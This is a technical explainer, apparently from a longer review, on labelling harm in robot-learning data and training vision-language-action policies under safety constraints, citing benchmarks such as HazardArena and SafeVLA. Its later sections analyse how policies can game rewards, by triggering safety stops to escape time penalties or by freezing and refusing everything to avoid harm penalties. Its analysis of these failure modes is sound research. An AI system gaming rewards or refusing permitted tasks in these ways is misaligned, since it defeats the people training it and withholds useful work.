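All the volunteers in the Mainz study were healthy adults. Fraunhofer IFF (2021) later calculated new limits for all 29 body regions from tests on over 100 people. But a builder can't infer from the Mainz measurements how hard a robot may bump into a toddler, a frail 85-year-old or a cat. The speed formula doesn't fit a child either, because a child's hand is lighter than the 0.6 kg it uses and may have a different stiffness. Labelling a contact with a child "below the limit" would give false reassurance, which is one reason to record who was harmed in a separate field.

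Cutting the power is the usual response to an emergency, but it makes a robot that balances on two legs fall over, possibly onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. An arm bolted to a table doesn't pose this danger. ISO is writing a standard for industrial robots that balance this way, ISO 25785-1. In February 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that the committee had more than 120 experts from 17 countries and aimed to publish in about May 2028. Until then, people labelling humanoid episodes have no dedicated standard for grading a fall that hits nobody. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and similarly found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

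### Harm that a force sensor can't measure

A robot that pours bleach into a dog's bowl can poison the dog without exerting any force on it. Labelling cases like this requires knowing what the objects are and how they affect each other. Researchers have tried several ways of producing such labels.

Chen and colleagues' HazardArena benchmark consists of matched pairs of simulated scenes. The two scenes in a pair require the same skill and similar movements, but a single detail makes one of them dangerous. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a cooktop in the unsafe one. Nobody has to label the episodes, because the designers decided in advance which scene is unsafe. The benchmark has 51 risk scenarios in seven categories: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, electricity and injury to people.

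The pairs also help explain why a policy fails at an unsafe task. A policy that doesn't put the power bank on the cooktop may have avoided the danger or may simply lack the skill. Lack of skill is less likely if it can put the power bank on the tray. Chen and colleagues trained four policies on safe demonstrations only. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the matching unsafe ones. The researchers then tested π0 on a real arm, with 100 attempts for each instruction and a soft mannequin in place of the baby. They compared ordinary training with training that added examples of the robot starting an unsafe task and then backing away.

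| Real task (unsafe version) | Safe version completed | Unsafe version completed | Unsafe version completed after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something dangerous to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
| Insert an object into a power outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette dangerously | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Throw away valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |
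| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

The average success rate on the safe tasks stayed about the same after refusal training, at 47.4%. This is strong evidence that labelled examples of danger can change what a policy does, but weaker evidence that the policy understands danger, because the same scene generator produced both the refusal examples and the tests. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs where the safe and unsafe versions looked and sounded alike.

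*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses rules instead of scene design. At every time step, the simulator checks conditions such as whether the arm has kept its distance from an obstacle, and it ends the episode if one is broken. The benchmark has 75 tasks, including some in which the robot has to reach around a human hand that is holding something. For training, a motion planner generated 20,000 candidate demonstrations for 40 of the tasks, and people screened them, leaving 19,664 without collisions.

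Of the eight policies that Cui and colleagues trained on these demonstrations, π0.5 did best overall. On the hardest version of the hand-avoidance tasks, it succeeded in 51% of attempts and collided in 10%. In most of the remaining attempts it failed without harming anything, for instance by freezing, swinging back and forth or reaching for the wrong object. A planner with exact knowledge of the scene succeeded in 87% and never collided. Increasing the safe demonstrations per task tenfold reduced π0.5's collisions only from 12.7% to 10.0%, so safe examples alone may be a slow way to teach a policy what to avoid.

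The simulator's rules are consistent and take no effort to apply, but they record only that a violation happened. Brushing a sleeve at low speed and hitting a hand end the episode with the same label. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset lacks unsafe episodes and call for detailed labels of unsafe events.

A third approach is to generate videos of accidents. *RoboShackles* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from DROID, a collection of real robot recordings. One model described a recording, a second edited its first frame to add a hazard, such as a knife next to a hand or an electrical appliance beside a full sink, and a third turned the edited frame into a video of the accident. Each clip's label came from its hazard category, and people reviewed every clip and removed the implausible ones. The dataset has 12,000 training clips, half of them hazardous, and 1,200 hazardous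 test clips. It covers direct harm, such as stabbing a hand, and indirect harm from fire, electricity, water and falling objects.

Yin and colleagues gave 13 robot models the first frame of each test clip and an instruction, and counted any movement above a tiny threshold as unsafe. Ten of the models moved every time. After training on the new clips, one model's rate of unsafe movement fell from 98.92% to 9.67%. Its success rate on ordinary simulated tasks also fell, from 73.7% to 64.1% on one robot and from 46.9% to 43.8% on another.

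Counting every movement as unsafe makes labelling simple but gives the wrong answer in some scenes. If a pan is about to boil over, the best action may be to turn off the stove, which this test would mark as unsafe. A robot that never moved would get a perfect score. In the training data, every hazardous clip is generated and every safe clip is a real recording, so a model could learn to stop when an image looks edited instead of when it looks dangerous. The published tests don't rule this out.

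Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark that draws on real accidents, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). The paper also introduced "constitutions", written safety rules that go into a model's prompt. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that such rules improved its models' results. For ASIMOV-2.0, the second version, Jindal and colleagues took injury descriptions from a US system that covers about 100 hospital emergency departments. They used a language model to rewrite these as short scenarios with possible robot actions, and a video model to turn some scenarios into clips of five to ten seconds.

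Five people labelled each text scenario and each video. The finished benchmark has 319 text scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images. The best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury from text about 92% of the time. On video, GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. The images test whether a model respects a robot's physical limits, such as the most it can lift, and even the best model pointed to an object that broke the stated limit in 38.6% of cases. Newer models may do better, but the gap between text and video is a reason for caution about using a general model to label harm in robot recordings.

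Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to judge whether tasks were unsafe. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the property hazards, such as throwing away a wallet. It also flagged a third of the safe fire-related scenes as unsafe. A reward model trained on its labels would fail to penalize property loss and would too often penalize safe actions near a stove.

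### Twenty harmful episodes in 10,000 pairs

Designers choose how much danger benchmarks like these contain, while ordinary robot recordings contain very little. Suppose one episode in 1,000 involves harm. A set of 10,000 preference pairs contains 20,000 episodes, so about 20 of them would be harmful. An even split across the six mechanisms in the schema would give about three examples of each. If one harmful episode in ten is severe, the dataset would contain two severe episodes on average, with a 13% chance of containing none.

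The usual accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem. Ignoring harm completely would make a reward model get at most about 20 of the 10,000 pairs wrong, lowering its accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. In text RLHF, people disagree with each other on about a quarter of pairs, so nobody would notice a difference that small.

Pairing episodes at random makes things worse, because the chance that both are harmful is one in a million. In 10,000 pairs, annotators will almost certainly never compare two harmful episodes. They may teach the reward model that a burn is worse than no burn, but not that a burn is worse than a scratched table. To teach the model to rank harms, a team has to deliberately pair harmful episodes with each other.

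Collecting more ordinary episodes is unrealistic. If each episode lasts 30 seconds, one robot would need about 8,300 hours, or nearly a year of running day and night, to produce 1,000 harmful ones. We would also have to let the robot cause harm 1,000 times.

### Finding examples without hurting anyone

Simulated collisions can supply labels for physical harm without injuring anyone. *A Virtual Pressure and Force Sensor for Safety Evaluation* describes software that takes a robot's planned path, calculates the force and pressure a collision would produce at points along it, and compares them with the ISO/TS 15066 limits. A recording of harmless motion can therefore supply many labels, each for a collision that could have happened. The results depend on assumptions about the body. In the published example, the robot hits a simulated forehead whose soft tissue has the properties of a pig's.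 The method covers only impact and crushing, and someone still has to estimate how likely a person is to be standing at each point.

Near misses are real events and more common than harm. HazardArena measures them with "commit", which marks when the robot reaches a position from which harm is almost certain to follow, even if it then drops the object. In simulation, π0 completed the unsafe task in 33% of attempts but reached this point in 61%, so counting near misses adds 28 examples per 100 attempts. It can also change which policy looks safer. On the power outlet task, NORA completed the unsafe action slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but reached the commit point much more often (62% against 46%).

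Annotators may label near misses by closeness instead of danger. A robot that hands somebody a cup has to come within a few centimetres of their hand. If every close approach counts as a near miss, training will produce a robot that can't hand anything over. The possible-severity field helps because a cup of cold water 2 cm from a hand has a low possible severity, while a knife at the same distance has a high one.

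Deliberately built risk scenes give the most control, since a team can create as many examples of each mechanism as it needs. Other projects, such as RedVLA, look for scenes that bring out unsafe behaviour in robot policies. Built scenes contain only the dangers that somebody thought of, and generated video can also contain physical errors that reviewers miss. *WorldPhy* (2026), in which four annotators with robotics experience judged about 2,000 generated robot videos, warns that these errors can be brief and take up a small part of the frame. In a collision clip, for example, a hand might bend before the gripper reaches it, which would teach the reward model the wrong moment of contact.

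Incident reports cover dangers that designers wouldn't think of. The hospital reporting system that ASIMOV-2.0 draws on records about 500,000 injuries a year, with details such as the patient's age and diagnosis. But most of these injuries didn't involve robots, and the reports contain no joint readings or video from before the accident. They also leave out anything too minor for a trip to the emergency department. They are best used as a list of situations to build in simulation, where a robot can produce the missing joint readings and video.

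A team that adds dangerous examples has to record how it chose them. If half of the training episodes are harmful but the real rate is one in 1,000, a model that estimates the probability of harm will overestimate it. An estimate of 50%, for example, should be corrected to 0.1%. Without a record of the original rate, nobody can make this correction, and the robot may refuse to do ordinary chores.

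Ethics limits what data researchers can collect on real hardware. For *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits*, researchers deliberately caused volunteers mild pain to measure contact limits. A university ethics committee approved the tests, the volunteers gave written consent, and the researchers insured them against injury. Nobody could run a similar study on severe injuries, and one on small children would be very hard to justify. Yin and colleagues generated their videos because filming robots really injuring people would be unethical. In HazardArena's real-robot tests, an operator stood by with an emergency stop, and safe substitutes replaced the dangerous materials.

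For direct harm, RoboShackles prompts a video model to show injury and bleeding, and people then have to review the generated videos. A labelling team should warn its annotators, limit how much of this material each one watches and let them decline it. Training data that pairs harmful instructions with the movements that carry them out could also teach a robot to hurt people. Both HazardArena and RoboShackles instead pair the instructions with a safe response, which is to back away in HazardArena and not to move in RoboShackles.

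### Delayed harm and disagreement

Robot recordings usually end soon after the task does, but harm may come later. A robot may cook a meal successfully but leave a pan handle sticking out over the stove's edge, and a child may pull the pan down an hour later. If a robot washes a chopping board badly, somebody who eats from it may fall ill the next day. RoboShackles covers some indirect harm, such as an overflowing sink, but its videos show the accident within the same short clip.

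One partial remedy is for the annotator to check the final images of the room and mark anything that could hurt somebody later, such as the pan handle or a wet floor. The annotator can then label delayed harm as a kind of near miss, but has to guess how likely the accident is, and most of these hazards never hurt anyone. The other option is to keep recordings for weeks and connect later accidents to the episode that caused them. A household robot might complete hundreds of tasks in that time, and people would also have moved things around, so annotators would often have to mark the cause as "unclear". Storing weeks of video from somebody's home is also a serious privacy problem. None of the four benchmarks follows a scene for long enough to test either remedy.

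Annotators will also disagree about harm, and current datasets mostly avoid the issue. Jindal and colleagues removed text scenarios on which their raters had low consensus. They kept videos only if at least 60% of raters agreed and the times they marked as the last chance to intervene were close together. Yin and colleagues discarded clips with ambiguous labels. HazardArena's designers decided which scenes were unsafe, so disagreement between annotators didn't arise. These choices make sense for a benchmark, which needs clear answers. But a reward model trained only on clear cases will have no guidance on unclear ones, such as whether a robot may carry a hot pan past a seated adult.

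If the data preserves disagreement between raters, someone still has to decide how to use it. For example, if three of five raters label an episode "none" and two label it "severe", a rule that accepts any label chosen by at least 60% of raters would count the episode as harmless. If "none" is 0 and "severe" is 3, the average is 1.2, close to "minor", which no rater chose. Using the worst rating would protect people best, but one very cautious rater could then make the robot useless. If the two raters noticed a danger that the others missed, showing everyone the relevant second of video might resolve the disagreement. If they accept less risk than the others, somebody has to decide how much risk the robot may take with other people. The people exposed to that risk, such as someone sitting next to a hot pan, may not be among the raters.

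## Combining harm labels with the task reward

With harm labels, a team can train a model to predict a harm cost for each episode alongside the task reward. The policy then has two scores to learn from, and training needs a rule for trading one against the other. The simplest rule subtracts harm from the task reward:

score = task reward − w × harm cost

### What goes wrong with one overall score

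Suppose the policy could learn either of two behaviours. Behaviour A succeeds in 95% of episodes and harms somebody in 1 of 1,000. Behaviour B succeeds in 85% and harms somebody in 1 of 100,000. A success earns a reward of 1, and a harmful episode incurs a penalty of 1 before weighting.

| Weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.940 | 0.850 | A |
| 100 | 0.850 | 0.849 | A |
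| 1,000 | −0.050 | 0.840 | B |

Behaviour A earns more reward than B unless the weight on harm exceeds about 101. Over 100,000 episodes, A completes 10,000 more tasks than B and causes 99 more harmful episodes, which is about 101 extra tasks per extra harmful episode. Nobody knows the right weight in advance. A builder who chose 50 because it sounded strict would get A, which harms people 100 times as often as B.

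The threshold also depends on things unrelated to harm. If B succeeded 94% of the time, a weight of just over 10 would be enough. If the builder added progress rewards that made each success worth 5 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to about 505, and a weight that was high enough to favor B might now be too low.

### A limit instead of a weight

The alternative is to set a limit on harm and let training find the best policy that respects it:

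maximise expected task reward, subject to expected harm cost ≤ d

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. If the limit d is one harmful episode in 10,000, A breaks it and B meets it, regardless of the reward for success. Somebody still has to choose d, but people can debate that limit more easily than a weight of 101.

The limit on harm cost only makes sense if the cost has a fixed zero. A Bradley-Terry cost model trained only on comparisons of which episode was more harmful wouldn't have one, so adding 100 to every cost would fit the labels just as well and put every episode over the limit. Training therefore also needs labels for how severe each harm was, including "none".

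The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ:

L = R − λ × (C − d)

Here R is the average task reward and C the average harm cost. Training adjusts the policy to raise L and adjusts λ to lower it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to a VLA. Each round works as follows:

1. The policy runs a batch of episodes, and the software records reward and cost separately.
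2. The software computes two advantages for each action, one for reward and one for cost. A positive cost advantage means the action led to more harm than expected.
3. PPO updates the policy using the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage.
4. The software compares the average cost with the limit and changes the price: λ ← max(0, λ + α × (C − d)).

SafeVLA searches for the penalty weight λ during training because the builder can't guess it in advance. It started λ at 0.001 and used a step size α of 0.035. On one task the limit was about 2.3 safety violations per episode. If a batch averages 12 violations, λ rises by 0.035 × 9.7, or about 0.34, which increases the penalty for harmful actions. If a later batch averages 1.5, λ falls by about 0.03, which gives the task reward more relative weight.

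*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) notes that the method provably converges under conditions that broadly require some policy to meet the limit with some margin. In practice, λ can overshoot and oscillate.

Rare harm makes the search much harder. With behaviour A and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the average cost exceeds the limit by only 0.0009. At SafeVLA's step size, λ would need more than three million rounds to climb past 101. About 60% of batches of 512 episodes would contain no harm, so λ would usually fall even though the policy was exceeding the limit. A builder would need a larger step size, cost averages over many batches, or a cost model that also responds to near misses.

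GRPO divides each score by the spread of scores within its group. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the weighted cost before this division distorts the trade-off between reward and cost. The spread then depends on λ, so raising the weight on one harm also changes how much the task reward and every other harm count. The paper's method divides reward and cost by their own spreads before combining them, which made training more stable in a grid game, a driving benchmark and maths problems.

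If costs measure severity, their fix has a drawback: it discards the size of the difference between episodes. In a group of two episodes, costs of 0.01 and 0.03 give cost advantages of −1 and +1, and so do costs of 0.1 and 0.9. Girgis and colleagues set the cost to 1 for breaking a rule and 0 otherwise, which suits a limit on how often violations happen better than a limit on how severe they are.

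### Why a limit on the average isn't enough

Suppose a bruise has a harm score of 1 and a severe injury has a score of 100. A policy that bruises somebody in 1 of 100 episodes has the same average score as one that severely injures somebody in 1 of 10,000, so a limit of 0.01 on the average permits both. Tail-risk measures are based on the worst episodes instead. The most common is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score over the worst k% of episodes, for a chosen k.

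| Measure | Bruise in 1 of 100 episodes | Severe injury in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all episodes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the worst 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| Average over the worst 0.01% | 1 | 100 |

The builder has to choose a small enough share, since the worst 1% still doesn't separate these two policies. For a share q, training can use the formula

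CVaR = minimum over η of [η + average of max(0, cost − η) / q]

where η is a threshold that training adjusts along with the policy. Only episodes that cost more than η affect the average, so the policy learns from the worst ones. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that added CVaR to text RLHF to steer models away from their worst responses.

A builder can also limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some level, for example allowing a cost above 50 in at most 1 of 100,000 episodes. This limit would rule out the policy that causes severe injuries but allow the one that causes bruises.

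Both measures need a lot of data. In a batch of 512 episodes, the worst 0.1% is about half an episode. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that estimates of both become unstable when the permitted rate is very low. Its method uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of an extreme cost from the mean and variance alone, and it stays stable when most episodes have some cost. Injuries are too rare to meet that condition, but a cost based on speed or distance near people might meet it.

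### SafeVLA

SafeVLA's costs came from rules in a simulator, not from human judgement. Zhang and colleagues used AI2-THOR, which simulates furnished homes, with 150,000 generated layouts and a library of 800,000 objects. A wheeled robot with an arm had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Each rule added 1 to the cost whenever the robot broke it:

| Cost | What the simulator checks |
|---|---|
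| Corner | The robot collides with something in a confined space |
| Blind spot | It hits an object that it saw earlier but that has left its view |
| Fragile collection | It disturbs items standing close together |
| Critical point | It moves an object that a tiny test push had shown to be unstable |
| Dangerous equipment | It touches a listed hazard, such as a lit stove or a gas canister |

None of the rules involves a person. SafeVLA started from SPOC, an imitation-trained policy that chooses among 20 discrete actions, so PPO could use exact probabilities. Training ran for 15 million steps on the simpler tasks and 25 million on the combined one. The comparison included FLaRe, which trains the same starting policy on task reward alone, and a version of FLaRe that subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation. Each cell below gives the success rate and the average cost per episode.

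| Method | Find an object | Pick it up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (SPOC) | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| FLaRe with fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report 83.58% less cost than FLaRe and a 3.85% gain in success, or about three percentage points. The cost figure matches the total over the three tasks. They also tried several fixed penalties, and every one that met the cost limit had a lower success rate than the adjustable multiplier. This is good evidence that a constraint can work on a VLA without reducing task success.

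The hazards in the training scenes also mattered. Training in single rooms without the built-in hazards raised the cost on the finding task from 1.9 to 5.0 and lowered success from 86.5% to 64.5%.

However, the limit was 20% of FLaRe's violation count, so it was based on how a clumsy policy behaved rather than on a standard of acceptable harm. SafeVLA still broke about eight rules per episode on the combined task. Every violation also counts the same, so bumping a wall twice is penalised more than knocking a knife off a table.

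Adding the five costs together can hide an increase in one of them. In a breakdown by rule, corner violations fell from 7.79 per episode under FLaRe to 0.54 under SafeVLA, but contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 to 0.065. The equipment numbers are small enough that the rise may be chance. A separate limit and multiplier for each kind of harm would guard against such an increase, which a single limit on the total would allow.

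Zhang and colleagues found that SafeVLA also eliminated the episodes with the highest safety costs, although the constraint limited only the average cost. SafeVLA's worst episode had about one thirty-fifth the safety cost of FLaRe's worst. They left severity weights and CVaR to future work. They also demonstrated the policy on a real two-armed robot, but did not run a measured trial.

For models that work with text and images, harm labels have come from human judgements. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji et al., 2025) used separate preferences for helpfulness and safety and trained under a safety constraint. Safety improved by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%.

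### Learned harm costs in 2026

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA with a learned cost inside a video model that predicts what the cameras would show after each action. A small network takes the predicted situation and the next eight actions and outputs the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. It learned from 1,500 simulated episodes for each set of tasks, half of them with collisions. An episode's cost is the average over its 16 riskiest steps, so a long safe stretch can't dilute a brief collision. CVaR, by contrast, averages over the worst episodes.

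The researchers tested it on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with obstacles:

| Method | Task success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of collision-free demonstrations | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| SafeVLA's method | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% |

When obstacles were in places that training hadn't covered, SafeDojo and SafeVLA both succeeded without a collision about 50% of the time. On real robot arms, SafeDojo averaged 70% over five tasks, though with few trials.

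SafeDojo also shows that using a multiplier doesn't fully remove the problem of choosing a weight. On one task, starting the multiplier at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.6 gave collision-free success rates of 38%, 58% and 26%. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, with a multiplier step size of 0.05. If the average cost is 0.1 over the limit, 20 updates raise the multiplier by 0.1, so it stays near its starting value for much of training. The trained policy met the limit on predicted cost, but SafeDojo notes that this doesn't prove it would do so in deployment.

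*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses a vision-language model to produce the cost. For navigation tasks, the model scores each image on five questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. The method adds the weighted scores and converts the sum into a safety margin, positive for safe situations and negative for unsafe ones. Calibrating this conversion requires only one label per episode, indicating whether anything unsafe happened. A person could supply that label from a recording.

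ShieldVLA switches between the task reward and safety during training instead of combining them through a penalty. A learned function estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. Training uses only the task reward where this estimate is well above zero, and only safety elsewhere. In a simulated navigation task, switching gave 54% success without a violation, compared with 33% for a Lagrangian penalty that used the same safety estimates.

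Across five simulated tasks, ShieldVLA's rate of success without violations was 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. Tayal and Nambi report an average reduction in safety cost of 57%, although the reductions they list for the individual tasks average about 47%. They haven't yet tested the method on physical robots.

A drop in measured harm doesn't prove that a model can predict harm. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) added scores from a vision-language model to the training of a simulated driver. Catastrophes fell from 31.6% to 19.4% of episodes in the hardest traffic, but in a separate racing test they found no evidence that the scores predicted collisions.

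These robot projects all deal with collisions and similar accidents during training in simulation. None of them fitted the harm cost to people's judgements of how badly a robot had hurt someone.

### Certified limits below the policy

Functional-safety engineers design the parts of a machine that protect people from injury, such as emergency stops and speed limiters. They hold that training can't provide this protection and that the robot needs certified limits that apply whatever the policy outputs. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint reports that conventional industrial robots follow fixed rules and behave the same way every time, while the behaviour of AI-driven humanoids is probabilistic. Agility's humanoids, for instance, work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory.

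Showing that a policy is safe through testing alone would be slow. A team would need about 300,000 harmless episodes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the policy harms people in fewer than 1 of 100,000 episodes. At 30 seconds each, those episodes would take 2,500 hours, and the team would have to start again whenever training changed the policy. A separate controller that caps the arm's speed doesn't change when the policy does, so engineers can verify it once.

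*VLSA* (2025) makes a similar case from within robot learning, arguing that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft goal and leaves the robot dependent on a model's probabilistic output. Its AEGIS filter corrects unsafe actions before the robot executes them. In SafeDojo's comparison, the filter lowered the share of successful episodes that included a collision from 25% to 12%. But overall success fell from 52.1% to 32.4%, so the robot completed fewer tasks collision-free than it did without the filter. AEGIS also relies on cameras to locate obstacles, which makes it harder to certify than a speed cap.

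Speed and force limits can't detect hazards that depend on context. A robot can hand a knife to a baby, or pour bleach into a dog's bowl, without exceeding either limit. A model that can detect these hazards may be too slow for an emergency, and Li and colleagues point out that a correct intervention can be useless if it comes late. One of the reward models described earlier takes 0.35 seconds to produce a score, and an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels about 18 cm in that time.

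The two approaches therefore suit different hazards:

| Hazard | Limits and stops below the policy | Learned harm cost |
|---|---|---|
| Arm swings towards a person | Cap its speed and force, or stop it | Teaches slower, wider paths, so the stop is rarely needed |
| Policy's computer crashes | Stop the robot | No protection |
| Robot hands a baby a knife | Allow it if the movement is gentle | Teaches the robot not to do it |
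| Robot mixes cleaning products | Allow it | Teaches the robot not to do it |
| Legged robot loses its balance | Control the fall | Teaches it to keep its distance when unsteady |

Cutting power isn't enough for the case in the last row. The founder of Neura Robotics told the Journal that the company's 176-pound humanoid first tries to recover and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Some companies are also giving the safety layer more context. For example, Nvidia's new system for humanoids interprets sensor data about possible hazards to determine whether to stop the robot.

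### Scoring stops and refusals

SafeVLA, SafeDojo and ShieldVLA all trained their policies without an underlying safety stop. Once a robot has one, the builder has to decide how much to penalize the policy for triggering it. If the arm rushes at somebody's hand and the stop halts it in time, nobody is hurt, but a harm penalty of zero would teach the policy that rushing is fine because the stop will intervene.

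Suppose that without the stop, the movement has a 50% chance of causing a severe injury, which has a harm score of 100. If the stop fails once in 1,000 times, the expected harm with it in place is 100 × 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.05. Under a limit of 0.01 per episode, the policy could trigger the stop in one episode out of five. If the builder instead counts the harm expected without the stop, the score is 50, and the policy can trigger the stop only once in 5,000 episodes. The policy's safety then doesn't depend on the stop. A simulator can measure this harm by replaying the same moment with the stop switched off.

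The penalty should apply to the action the policy proposed, even if the safety layer slowed or blocked it. It should also depend on what caused the intervention. If someone walks into the robot's path and the robot brakes in time, the policy's action was not at fault, and a penalty would train the policy to avoid rooms with people in them. The policy also should not be penalized for false alarms.

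Ending the episode at a stop can create a different loophole. If training deducts 0.01 from the reward for every second, a stop with a minute left avoids a deduction of 0.6. A policy that is performing poorly could learn to trigger stops to avoid the penalty. The builder can close this loophole by deducting the remaining time penalty at the stop, or by letting the episode continue once the area is clear.

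Penalising stops pushes the policy towards doing nothing, which never harms anybody directly. Tetteh and Fleming note that judging drivers by penalty per episode can favour policies that make little progress. The task reward has to counter this. In SafeDojo, removing the task reward reduced the success rate to 3%. Freezing during a safe task should therefore receive the same reward as failing it, and tests should report harm per completed task as well as per episode.

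Refusals need different scores for safe and dangerous instructions. Suppose refusing a dangerous instruction scores 1, the same as completing a safe task, and refusing a safe one scores 0. If an instruction has probability p of being dangerous, refusing scores p on average. If the policy completes 90% of safe tasks, attempting the instruction scores 0.9 × (1 − p) on average, minus the expected harm penalty. With a penalty of 8 for carrying out a dangerous instruction, after multiplying by λ, refusing scores higher whenever p exceeds about 9%. Without the penalty, refusing scores higher only when p exceeds about 47%.

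The share of dangerous instructions in training also affects whether the policy learns to refuse everything. If half are dangerous, a policy that refuses everything earns 0.5 on average. A weak policy that attempts everything but completes only 30% of safe tasks earns 0.15, before any harm penalty, so early training would push it towards refusing. If one in ten is dangerous, refusing everything earns 0.1 and attempting everything earns 0.27 before the penalty. Pairs like HazardArena's, in which one detail separates the safe version from the dangerous one, then reward the policy for detecting that detail.

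## Training a policy that outputs continuous actions

Once the software can score episodes for task success and harm, a training algorithm has to update the policy to improve its scores. Text RLHF usually does this with PPO or GRPO. VLA-RL and SimpleVLA-RL used the same algorithms on robot policies that output tokens. But many leading robot models generate movements by flow matching, and neither algorithm works on them without changes.

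### What PPO and GRPO need from a policy

Both algorithms learn from actions that a slightly older version of the policy took. For each action, they compare the probabilities that the new and old versions assign to it:

ratio = π_new(action) / π_old(action)

Here π stands for the policy. Training then maximises

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and "clip" keeps the ratio within a fixed range, from 0.8 to 1.2 if ε is 0.2. Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 10% and the action turned out better than expected. Training makes the action more likely, but once its probability reaches 12%, raising it further earns nothing. This stops one batch of lucky episodes from changing the policy too much. GRPO uses the same ratio and differs in how it computes the advantage.

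Computing the ratio for a token policy takes almost no computation, because the software only has to multiply the probabilities of the action's seven tokens. If each token becomes 3% more likely, the ratio for the whole action is 1.03⁷, or 1.23, which exceeds the limit.

A flow-matching policy outputs a movement with no probability attached. It draws random noise and moves it towards an action in a few steps, called denoising steps:

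next = current + velocity × step size

Only the starting noise is drawn at random, and the flow then turns it into a movement deterministically. The movement still has a probability density, the continuous counterpart of a probability, which depends on how likely the starting noise was and how much the flow squeezed or stretched the space around it. If the flow squeezes a range of noise 1 unit wide into a range of movements 0.1 units wide, the density rises tenfold.

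An exact formula for the log-density exists, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *ReinFlow* why it is impractical. At every point along the path, the software must compute how each number's velocity changes with that number, and a one-second chunk for the shirt-folding robot has 700 numbers. Random sampling can estimate the sum of these rates with little compute, but the estimate is noisy, and using only a few large steps adds another error. An error of 0.2 in the log-density changes the ratio by 22%, more than PPO allows.

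### A KL penalty that ignores distance

The KL penalty needs the same probabilities. Even when tokens supply them, the penalty can fail to measure how far a movement has changed.

Suppose the reference policy gives bin 128 a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 255 bins. The new policy has the same shape, but its peak is in a different bin. The KL divergence is then

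(0.9 − 0.1/255) × ln(0.9 / (0.1/255)) ≈ 7.0

in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. The position of the new peak doesn't appear in the formula. If the policy instead used a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a spread of σ, moving the peak by a distance d would give a divergence of d²/2σ². The table uses a spread of 5 bins and the 0.4 mm bins from the earlier example.

| New peak | Change in the movement | KL with tokens | KL with a Gaussian |
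|---|---|---|---|
| Bin 129 | 0.4 mm | 7.0 | 0.02 |
| Bin 250 | 4.8 cm | 7.0 | 298 |

With β at 0.1, the token policy's penalty is 0.7 for either change, while the Gaussian policy's is 0.002 for the small change and about 30 for the large one. A trained token policy may give nearby bins more probability than distant ones, which would make its penalty depend partly on distance. This is less likely with FAST tokens, because two tokens with neighbouring numbers can represent quite different movements.

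The Gaussian penalty measures distance between the policy's action values, which may differ from physical distance. Turning a shoulder joint by one degree moves a gripper 1.2 cm if the gripper is 70 cm from the joint. The same turn at a wrist joint moves a fingertip less than 2 mm if the fingertip is 10 cm from the joint. The penalty also treats a 5 cm change in empty air the same as a 5 cm change towards somebody's hand, so it can't replace a harm cost.

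### Adding noise to the flow

Zhang and colleagues get around the missing probability by adding a little noise at every denoising step:

next = current + velocity × step size + σ × random noise

Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian centred on the point the flow would have reached without noise, and its density is easy to calculate. Adding up the log-densities of the steps gives the log-density of the whole path from starting noise to final action. A second, small network outputs the standard deviation σ and trains alongside the policy.

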